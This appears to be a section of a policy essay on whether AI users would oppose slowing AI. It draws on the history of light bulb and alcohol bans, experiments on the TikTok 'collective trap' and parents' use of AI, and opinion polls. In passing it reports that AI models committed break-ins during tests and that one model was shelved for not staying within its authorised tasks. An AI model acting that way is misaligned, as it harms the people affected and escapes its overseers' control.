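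The limits still provoked a political backlash. In July 2011 the House of Representatives voted 233 to 193 to repeal them, short of the two-thirds majority the procedure required, and that December Congress cut off money for enforcing them. Most people seem to have been less upset. In a USA Today/Gallup poll in February 2011, 61 percent of Americans called the 2007 law good and 31 percent called it bad.

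Incandescents disappeared only under a stricter limit of 45 lumens (units of light output) per watt. A 60-watt incandescent bulb produces about 800 lumens, or 13 per watt, while an equally bright 9-watt LED produces about 89 per watt. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022) explains that Congress had set this limit as a fallback, which applied because the department failed to complete its own rule as required.

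The first Trump administration had blocked the limit in 2019. The manufacturers' association said that LEDs already accounted for roughly 70 percent of general-purpose bulbs and that no company had made an incandescent bulb that met the limit, according to Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards*. The Biden administration revived the limit and required shops to comply from August 2023. By then many households had switched voluntarily. In a federal survey, the share using LEDs for most or all of their indoor lighting rose from 4 percent in 2015 to 47 percent in 2020.

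Politicians still disagree about the rules. In 2025 Senator Mike Lee and Representative Craig Goldman introduced the Liberating Incandescent Technology Act, which would repeal the 45-lumen limit. Hill Heat's *Markup of the Slaughter Our Sequoias Act, Permit Reform Bills* (2026) lists the bill on the 30 September 2026 agenda of the Senate energy committee, which Lee chairs. In July 2026 the Department of Energy proposed making new efficiency standards harder to adopt, citing people's freedom to choose their light bulbs. The proposal repeals no existing bulb standard, according to inside.lighting. Federal law generally forbids the department to weaken a standard already in effect, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump administration moves to gut energy efficiency rules for home appliances*.

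When the repeal bill appeared, inside.lighting (2025) doubted that manufacturers or buyers would return to incandescent bulbs. Politicians evidently still think it worth defending the right to buy a product that most people have stopped buying. Campaigners may therefore face opposition to a ban long after users have stopped losing much from it.

### Alcohol

From January 1920, the Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibited making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Forty-six of the 48 states ratified it, so a ban can pass even when people enjoy the product. Many states had already banned alcohol, the Anti-Saloon League was a powerful lobby, and the war with Germany had turned people against brewers with German names. Some supporters had also expected beer and light wine to remain legal, until Congress set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol.

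During Prohibition, legal alternatives to alcohol included soft drinks, coffee and "near beer" with almost all the alcohol removed. These could quench a thirst but could not make anyone drunk, which was what many drinkers wanted. The best substitute for legal alcohol was therefore illegal alcohol. People bought it from bootleggers, made wine at home or persuaded a doctor to prescribe whisky. Compared with buying alcohol legally, they faced higher prices, the risk of arrest and, sometimes, poisoning. In 1930 a contaminated ginger extract, popular for its high alcohol content, paralysed tens of thousands of people.

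Prohibition reduced drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that alcohol consumption at first fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent over the next several years. Nobody recorded illegal sales, so they inferred these figures from arrests for drunkenness and deaths from alcohol-related causes such as liver disease. The recovery suggests that drinkers still wanted alcohol and found new suppliers.

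Prohibition ended in December 1933, after voters elected delegates to state conventions on repeal. About 73 percent of the votes went to delegates who favoured it. The Great Depression had helped the case for repeal, because governments wanted tax revenue and the unemployed wanted jobs. Gang violence had also discredited the law. But the gangs were fighting over a market that existed because drinkers were attached to alcohol, whereas people who cared about incandescent bulbs mostly just bought spares.

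### Whether the substitute or the ban comes first

In some of these cases, people could already buy a good substitute when the ban took effect. Cotton growers had insecticides other than DDT by 1972, and Americans could buy cheap LEDs instead of incandescent bulbs in 2023. Voters can try the substitute before judging such a ban, but the ban may achieve less because many users have already switched. Austrians could likewise get electricity from other power stations when they rejected a nuclear reactor, and existing AI models could serve as substitutes during a pause on newer ones.

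Other bans are meant to encourage companies to develop a substitute. A company has little reason to invest in a replacement while the original is legal and cheap, but a firm deadline gives it reason to expect a market. The clearest success is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies had largely dropped their research on new refrigerants in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. They resumed it as a treaty approached, and by the early 1990s car makers were installing air conditioners that used a replacement.

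Light bulbs are a mixed case. The EU began banning incandescent bulbs before LEDs were cheap, and the American law of 2007 created a prize for an LED that could replace the 60-watt bulb, which Philips won in 2011. These measures gave manufacturers a reason to develop LED bulbs faster. But demand for phone and television screens was already making LEDs better and cheaper, so nobody can say how much later affordable LED bulbs would have arrived without the bans.

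Under a ban of this kind, users have to trust a forecast that can be wrong. Prohibition's supporters hoped that people would lose the habit of drinking, but many did not. Users bear the full loss until the substitute arrives, so opponents have their best chance of overturning the ban during that period. A long deadline, like the one for the chlorine plants, reduces that risk but lets the product's harm continue for longer.

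The next American light bulb standard relies on such a forecast, with much less at stake. The Department of Energy's *DOE Finalizes Efficiency Standards for Lightbulbs to Save Americans Billions* announces a minimum of more than 120 lumens per watt for the most common bulbs made or imported from 25 July 2028. The 9-watt LED in the example above would fail. A Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee summary of Lee's bill cites reports that more than 99 percent of LEDs on the market would fail too. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, however, says that major manufacturers largely supported the standard. A bulb that just met the standard would use a little under 7 watts and save the living-room lamp's owner only about 40 cents a year. She would also lose little if the better bulbs cost slightly more.

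## What a pause on AI would and would not take from users

The main proposals for slowing or pausing AI would mostly leave today's chatbots on sale. The fourth premise, that restraint would remove benefits people already enjoy, is therefore largely false. Users would wait longer for better models, and patients might wait longer for medicines those models could help discover. Some proposals could still affect existing services, because officials could refuse to approve a finished model or could limit the chips it runs on.

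### The proposals side by side

PauseAI (2024) calls for a halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), if its training took over 10²⁵ calculations, or if its developers expected it to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans, would be exempt. A later version, PauseAI (2025), replaces the mention of GPT-4 in the headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems".

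PauseAI would also create an international agency to approve deployments and keep models with dangerous capabilities off the market. PauseAI does not specify whether models people already use would need approval. If they did, some might be rejected. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at other organisations by models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all disclosed in 2026 and mostly committed during tests. Companies would also need the agency's approval for new training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, so companies would need approval even to train models small enough to run on a phone.

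The October 2025 statement would prohibit only the development of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which the organisers think could help people flourish. *The perpetual technological cage* reproduces the statement with a background paragraph that makes the same distinction. Under this prohibition, chatbots could keep improving until they came close to superintelligence. But a company can't be sure before a training run how capable the result will be, so a cautious regulator might stop the company well before that point.

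In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues for keeping AI tools but forgoing superhuman systems that combine high intelligence, generality and the ability to act on their own. AlphaFold would be unaffected because it is extremely good at only one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. How much users and patients would lose depends on what such tools can achieve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the largest medical gains to come from AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does, including planning experiments, and a collection of narrow tools might not be able to do that.

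*Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories want to have these methods available in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet, so users would lose nothing for now.

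In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models more slowly, but writes that this "does not mean halting model training". He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation. One measure is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones, but ordinary customers could use it. Another would let the government block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

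| Proposal | Today's products | Improvements | Gains delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Stay, unless they need approval and fail | No more powerful general models without proof of safety | Those that need more powerful general models |
| October 2025 statement | Stay | Continue short of superintelligence | Those that only superintelligence could bring |
| Aguirre | Mostly stay | Continue for tools | Those that need autonomous, superhuman general systems |
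| *Pacing the Frontier* | Stay | Continue for now | None until governments use the new powers |
| Amodei | Stay | Continue more slowly | Possibly cures and economic growth, by a year or two |

### A six-week delay

Anthropic has already tried a small slowdown. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

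The delay may achieve little. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He expects an industry-wide waiting period of 60 to 90 days to postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would deprive users of far more improvements than anything Amodei proposes.

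### The current model as the substitute

As with the light bulb bans, how much a user would lose from a development pause depends on the substitute. The substitute for the next model is the one she already uses, so she would not have to switch products. If she values her current chatbot at $11 a month and would value the next one at $15, she would lose $4 of value a month while the pause lasts.

Even $4 may overstate what a typical user would lose from a pause. In the surveys of how much money Americans would accept to give up AI, individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though companies released better models during that time. A programmer who hands long tasks to AI may lose much more, because better models make the most difference in that kind of work.

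The current model would also become outdated, because its training data includes nothing about later events and would cover less and less of the latest software that programmers use. Web search can fill many of these gaps, and companies could fill others with small updates if the rules allowed further training of old models.

### Losing something and never having it

People tend to mind losing something they have more than not getting something equally good. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a mug and asked how much money they would want for it. Other students chose between receiving a mug and receiving various sums. Everyone would end up with either a mug or money, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 and the typical chooser only $3.12. A law that withdrew ChatGPT would put users in the position of the mug owners, whereas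 a pause would make them more like the choosers.

Some of the gap between selling and buying prices may come from confusion about the task. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that the two prices for mugs no longer differed significantly once people had careful instructions and practice. Expectations can also make a missed improvement feel like a loss. Users have come to expect a better model every few months, and someone who bought a year's subscription hoping for the next one may feel cheated if it never arrives.

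People who need something badly enough will also fight for it before they have it. In October 1988, about a thousand AIDS activists protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency later made it easier for patients to get drugs that were still in trials. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his argument could appeal to patients in a similar way. However, the AIDS activists wanted specific drugs, and nobody can yet name a medicine that an AI pause would delay.

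A pause could lead to millions of deaths if Amodei is right about the cures. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would eventually prevent a quarter of those deaths and a one-year pause delayed this by a full year, 15 million more people would die. The pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.2 percentage points (15 million divided by 8.2 billion people). The quarter is only an illustration, and the delay to medicine could be shorter than the pause, since clinical trials take years and scientists could keep using existing models.

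### Limits that could reach existing services

Companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them. If a treaty froze the number of chips while ChatGPT's audience kept growing, OpenAI might have to ration answers or raise prices. But a halt to training would free many chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development and about $2 billion on running models for customers. If companies could keep those chips and use them to answer questions, a pause might make chatbots faster or cheaper.

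Limits on computing may also become stricter. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)* provides for lowering its thresholds over time, because better algorithms let developers build more powerful systems with the same computing power. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes its numerical limits as best guesses that need further study. A lower limit on training would leave finished models in place but could stop companies from updating or replacing them. If the limit also covered running models, users could lose the product.

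PauseAI also suggests considering limits on the publication of methods that make models cheaper to train or run, and on improvements to chips, because it fears that someone could eventually train a superintelligence on a home computer. These measures could keep AI services expensive. Slower progress in chips would also affect people who buy phones and games consoles but never use a chatbot.

A halt to tool use, which lets a model search the web, run code or operate other software, would take away features people already have. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said the pause would also cover "inference with tool-use" (running a finished model with such tools).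 News organisations treated this mainly as a pause in training, but a law with equally broad wording could stop a customer's chatbot from looking up train times or correcting her spreadsheet.

A pause could also lead companies to offer less for free. Investors help pay for free chatbots partly because they expect future models to earn much more, and a pause might weaken that expectation. However, companies would also save the cost of training the next model.

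### When users lost access

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order against OpenAI, objecting to its use of personal data for training and its failure to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy until 28 April, when it restored access with new privacy controls and age checks. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the authority's decision disproportionate.

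The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's ban on more than 8,000 programmers who posted code on GitHub. Compared with programmers elsewhere in Europe, the Italians produced about 50 percent less in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Google searches for ways around the block increased, as did use of Tor, software that can hide a user's country. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that people quickly evaded the ban but lost working time in the process.

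The 50 percent figure should be treated with caution. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people had built their working habits around it. Far more people now use chatbots at work, so a ban today could disrupt much more. A development pause would leave existing chatbots working, so users would have no reason to install Tor.

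OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o under very different conditions, removing it from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It offered GPT-5 as a better substitute, but many users found the new model colder, and some grieved as if they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the "#keep4o" campaign and found that some people relied on the model for work and others were emotionally attached to it. Being denied a choice helped turn their separate complaints into a collective protest.

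In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and on 13 February it did. This time it gave two weeks' notice and kept to its decision despite renewed protests. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, and the percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity because free users could no longer select it. OpenAI had by then made newer models warmer and let users adjust their style, so the substitute had improved for most people, though evidently not for the protesters.

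The protesters wanted GPT-4o specifically, and some preferred it to a more capable successor. A pause on training would not have threatened GPT-4o and might even have helped the protesters, since OpenAI would have had no newer model to replace it with.

By contrast, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, before the public had used it. The company had planned an October release, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorised tasks, according to Reuters. KTVU includes the decision in a list of safety events and mentions OpenAI researchers' concerns but no customer complaints. That is weak evidence about how customers felt, but they had good reason to be calmer than GPT-4o's users, because they had formed no habits around GPT-6.1 Astra and could not compare it with the models they already had.

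### Whether to ask for a "pause"

Advocates of restraint disagree about whether "pause" is a good word for what they want. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praises *Pacing the Frontier* for avoiding it. He thinks the signatories gained support by talking about "pacing" and asking only for preparations. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still sign. He also notes that many opponents ignored the distinction.

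Soares thinks the statement is too soft and objects to its opening sentence, which presents AI as something that could create a dramatically better future. He compares this to engineers who promote a bridge as a way to improve commutes while experts argue about whether it will collapse. Mowshowitz finds him too harsh but would also have preferred a stronger opening. Part of their disagreement is about how to talk to people who like AI. Mentioning the benefits reassures those people but may also make the danger seem smaller, as praise for a technology did in the affect heuristic experiments.

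Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and he values the technology's benefits. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume the work, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Lifland's proposal is easier to sum up in one word than Amodei's, but voters might wrongly think it means switching off ChatGPT.

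Milder language has not won over the people who would have to agree, but their objections have not been about consumers losing chatbots. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that reactions to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it marketing before Anthropic's stock market flotation to calling it nowhere near enough. President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold China back.

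## Why people who use a product may still want it restricted

People decide whether to use a product when others already use it, and those who do may still wish that nobody did. The third premise, that private benefits lower support for restraint, leaves out this possibility because it treats using a product as a sign of being glad that it exists. In one experiment, American students who used TikTok wanted $55 on average to give it up alone for four weeks, but would have paid $24 for everyone at their university to give it up together. Parents are similarly torn over AI for schoolwork. Whether adults feel this way about their own chatbots is unknown.

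### A trap in numbers

Suppose a school class discovers a new app. The table shows what a month of it is worth to one student, compared with nobody having it.

| | No classmates use it | All her classmates use it |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | +$10 | −$20 |
| She does not use it | $0 | −$50 |

A student finds an app mildly entertaining, which is worth $10 to her. If her whole class uses it, it also makes her feel watched and compared, which is as bad for her as losing $30. Staying off it would then be even worse, because she would miss the jokes and the invitations. She is therefore better off using the app whatever the others do, by $10 if none of them use it and by $30 if all of them do.

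Her classmates reason the same way, so they all use the app and each ends up at −$20. They would each gain $20 if they all dropped it, but then each would be tempted to start again for the $10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An economist who offered this student money to give up the app would find that she wanted $30 a month, and might conclude that the app made her $30 better off. In fact it makes her $20 worse off. The two amounts differ by the cost of being left out:

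payment to quit alone = value of the product's existence − value of being a non-user

30 = −20 − (−50)

If non-users lose nothing when others use a product, the last term is zero and the payment measures the product's value correctly.

### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, estimated both amounts for real products. In the summer of 2023 they recruited students from universities across the United States and asked those who used TikTok or Instagram about deactivating their accounts for four weeks. After practising with a ride-hailing account, each student answered three sets of questions:

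1. How much money would she want to deactivate her account while everyone else kept theirs?
2. How much would she want if the researchers had asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate too?
3. Would she rather that all of them, herself included, deactivated their accounts or kept them? If she preferred deactivation, how much money would she turn down to bring it about? If not, how much would she need to agree to it?

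The researchers told students that they would carry out some of these choices, at a price drawn by a computer. Exaggerating could not raise the price, but it could make a student miss a payment she would have been happy to accept. For the last set of questions, the researchers also promised to pay the other students as much as each required, so she did not have to worry about making her friends worse off.

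| Answers from users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted once the others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who preferred everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The result is clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. Most Instagram users did not want everyone to quit, and the median user valued keeping the platform going at $10.

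Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which hardly anyone uses for fear of being left out, to test whether students simply disliked technology companies or were confused by the questions. Students placed a clearly positive value on map apps even when the choice applied to everyone. However, when they ranked the options, 25 percent most wanted everyone to give up map apps, so some of the hostility to TikTok may be a more general dislike of phones.

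The researchers also asked users who would prefer a world without their platform why they stayed on it. Fear of missing out was the most common answer, given by 76 percent of these Instagram users and 40 percent of these TikTok users. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. Addiction is a different problem from fear of missing out, since someone who can't stop scrolling may want the app gone even if none of her friends use it.

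The mass deactivation never took place because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. They concede that their wording came close to deception. Students in the Instagram and maps experiments thought, on average, that there was about a 45 percent chance the deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep Instagram, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

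Selection is a more serious problem, because only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of participants said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many students are in a trap, though 39 percent is still a large share.

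A month without TikTok on one campus is also much less than a ban. Although 60 percent of TikTok users chose the month without it, only 33 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Some of those who chose the month may have wanted only a temporary break.

### AI for teenagers

Parents face a similar dilemma over AI and homework. If classmates hand in essays that a chatbot has polished, a teenager who writes her own may get lower marks even if she learns more. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this worry affects what parents will pay for AI. The main experiment, in spring 2025, involved 993 American parents of children aged 13 to 18.

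Each parent named the most she would pay for three months of Claude Pro, a chatbot subscription worth $60, for her child's schoolwork. She answered four times, supposing that 20, 40, 60 and then 80 percent of teenagers in her state used AI. To give parents a reason to answer honestly, one participant in a hundred would receive either the subscription or some money, depending on her answer for the percentage closest to the true one.

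Average willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. As use rose from 20 to 80 percent, average willingness to pay rose by more than 60 percent, from roughly $17 to $28.

Before naming a price, every parent read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half of the parents, chosen at random, also read a warning that high school students in a field experiment scored nearly 20 percent lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without the chatbot they had used for a semester.

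At the start, the average parent thought AI improved students' reasoning. Parents who read the warning came to think it did harm, but they would pay only 36 cents less for the subscription than parents who hadn't read it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then asked whether parents would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that all students learn as they did before it existed. Of the parents who had read only about the benefits, 44 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of those who had also read the warning. In total, 458 of the 993 parents, or 46 percent, had a child who used AI and would have preferred that no student could use it.

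### Other explanations for the parents' answers

Parents might have paid more when other teenagers used AI because they took its popularity as a sign of quality. To check, the researchers told each of another 674 parents that either about 40 or about 80 percent of teenagers in their state used AI. Both figures were true, because they came from different samples of earlier responses. The two groups gave Claude Pro similar ratings and were about equally likely to favour a ban, so parents do not seem to have taken popularity as a sign of quality.

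Fear of falling behind explains only some of the contradiction between what parents did and what they wanted. When the researchers asked the 458 parents why they allowed AI when they would rather nobody had it, about 20 percent cited this fear. It was the most common answer, but others said they allowed AI only for limited purposes or outside schoolwork, or that they couldn't control what their child did.

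Warnings did lower demand in two other experiments. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes one in which nobody read about AI's benefits. There the same warning lowered willingness to pay by $4.22, or about a fifth, and made parents less sensitive to what other teenagers did. In the later experiment, a stronger warning lowered demand even though parents had read about the benefits. In both experiments, parents would still pay more when more teenagers used AI.

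The increase of more than 60 percent may be a little high as well. Each parent in the main experiment saw all four shares together, which may have suggested that her answers should differ. In a smaller experiment with 186 parents, each saw only one share, and the average answer was $17.98 for 20 percent and $26.02 for 80 percent, a difference of 45 percent.

Half the people who started the main experiments failed a question about how the payments worked and could not continue, so the results describe unusually attentive parents. The subscription was also an upgrade, since nearly 95 percent of the teenagers in the main experiment already used AI, mostly through free versions. The researchers did not test whether a warning would lead parents to forbid the free versions.

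### What a campaigner can expect from a warning

The main experiment's warning raised support for a ban by 13 percentage points, although it would appear to have failed if judged only by what parents would pay. Continued use of a product is therefore poor evidence that people have ignored a warning about it, and AI campaigners should not expect ChatGPT's audience to shrink as concern about AI grows.

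Someone who signs a petition to restrict a product while using it every day is therefore not necessarily a hypocrite. If the student in the example deleted the app on her own, she would lose $30 and the trap would remain. A pledge that took effect only once most of the class had signed would cost her much less. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of voluntary coordination, along with taxes and limits on children's use. They think the case for regulation is strongest for features that make life worse for people without an account, because a company can use these to increase demand without improving its product.

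Support for a ban depends on the product's design. Another group of parents considered two educational tools, Khanmigo, which guides students through problems, and Photomath, which supplies the answers. Parents were willing to pay more for either tool when other teenagers used it, and the increase was similar for both. But 56 percent would ban maths solvers like Photomath, compared with 39 percent for structured tutors like Khanmigo. A campaign against AI in general would lose some people who might support a rule against the more harmful kind.

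About 95 percent of the parents in the main experiment used AI themselves, and a school ban would not have stopped them. Asking people to support a restriction on their own chatbot use is a harder test. The TikTok experiment is closer to that test because the students would have lost their own accounts too.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia is trying to get children out of such a trap by law. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account. The law does not punish children or parents, but companies that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

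In a YouGov poll in November 2024, shortly before parliament banned under-16s from having social media accounts, 77 percent of Australians supported the ban. In October 2026, CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* still described the vast majority as in favour. Many of these supporters presumably use social media, but as adults they could keep their accounts. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, call community support "mixed" because many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives. A teenager who was 15 when the law took effect is a witness in a High Court challenge to it.

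Most Australian children under 16 still use social media despite the ban. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years, and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the results after three months. The share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share who used social media, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. According to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*, University of Newcastle researchers who followed 408 young people found insufficient evidence of a substantial early effect.

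The classroom example shows why such a small change is unlikely to free students from the trap. If the amounts in the table vary in proportion to the share of classmates on the app, a fall in use from 85.9 to 81.5 percent would reduce a student's gain from using it from about $27 a month to about $26. A child who obeyed the law would therefore still lose most of what she feared missing.

Compliance is low partly because enforcement is weak. About half of the children who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age. Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September 2026, according to *Ten Months Logged Out?*, an article in the church magazine Insights. The article also reports that the share of children using messaging apps every day rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent. If group chats can supply the jokes and invitations, giving up TikTok may become easier. Children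 don't seem to have turned to AI instead, since Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their use of chatbots.

Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, had a plan for the state that prompted the national law. He expected children to find ways around the law, but argues that they still use social media less than they would without a "community standard". Such a standard could take years to form, and the published surveys cover only three months.

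The voters in Australia were adults and the law applies to children, so the case is so far better evidence that a popular product can lose a vote than that users will restrict themselves.

### Chatbots for adults and a pause on frontier AI

No comparable experiment on adults' use of chatbots, or on a pause in frontier AI, appears to have been published. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, use a mathematical model to show how sensible individual decisions to use AI could leave everyone worse off. As people publish more AI-generated material, developers train new models on it, and the models' output can become less accurate and less varied. Baumann and Akçay did not ask any users whether they would prefer a world without AI.

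Some adult uses of AI are competitive. If most applicants for a job use a chatbot to improve their letters, an applicant who doesn't may look careless, though the employer still hires only one of them. But someone who asks a chatbot to explain her blood test benefits whether or not her neighbours do the same. Education and social life are probably more competitive than most of what adults do with chatbots, so a smaller share of adults than of students or parents may be trapped into using a product because others do.

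The estimate that AI is worth $172 billion a year to American users doesn't show how much of their demand comes from competition. The survey asked people about giving up AI by themselves, so the total includes any fear of falling behind colleagues. A better survey would also ask an accountant, for example, how much she would want to be paid to give up AI for a month if every other accountant gave it up too. If she would accept much less than she would for giving it up alone, or would even pay for everyone to stop, much of her demand would come from competition.

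A pause on frontier AI would raise a different question, because users would keep the chatbots they have and go without newer ones. The closest evidence comes from a survey of 500 Americans by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in which 91 percent of iPhone owners said they would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year.

But the question was hypothetical, and the owners had a financial reason that most chatbot users lack. Upgrading to a new iPhone costs hundreds of dollars each time, whereas chatbot users often get a better version at no extra charge.

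## Whether AI users oppose slowing AI

People who use AI regularly think better of it than other people do, but most don't seem to oppose slowing it down. In an April 2023 poll, 64 percent of weekly users supported a pause on advanced AI, compared with 52 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. No newer published poll appears to include the same comparison, but figures from 2026 imply that roughly half or more of chatbot users under 30 think AI is developing too fast.

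### Use rose and opinion did not improve

Americans stayed wary of AI on some questions and grew more negative on others as the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in early 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55 percent of 1,397 adults surveyed from 19 to 23 March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025. Much of that increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent.

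In late June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, while 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned had risen from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by August 2023. Concern therefore rose before most people had tried a chatbot and has barely changed since.

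Several polls have asked about the pace of AI development. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes one from 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. Fox News (2026) polled registered voters in January 2026, and Pew asked about pace in its February survey. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the results of a poll that the firm Public First conducted for Politico that month in six countries, including the United States.

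| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | For slower AI | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow down or speed up AI development | 72% | 8% speed up |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 US voters | Pace of AI's use | 60% too fast | 30% right pace, 6% too slow |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Pace of AI's advance | 63% too quickly | 19% right pace, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
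| Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quickly | About 25% right pace, 8% too slow |
| Irtafax, September 2026 | Over 2,000 in each country | Pause or continue work on more powerful AI | 45–51% pause | 31–40% continue |

Support was lowest when the question named a specific remedy. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may, for example, prefer stricter testing to a pause. The Politico question also included a reason to continue, that more powerful AI could greatly benefit humanity.

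Americans want to slow AI development, but very few want to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which is based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults. They hope for medical and scientific breakthroughs and think the country has to compete with China. In an undated American poll by Public First, more people called banning new AI research a bad idea than a good one.

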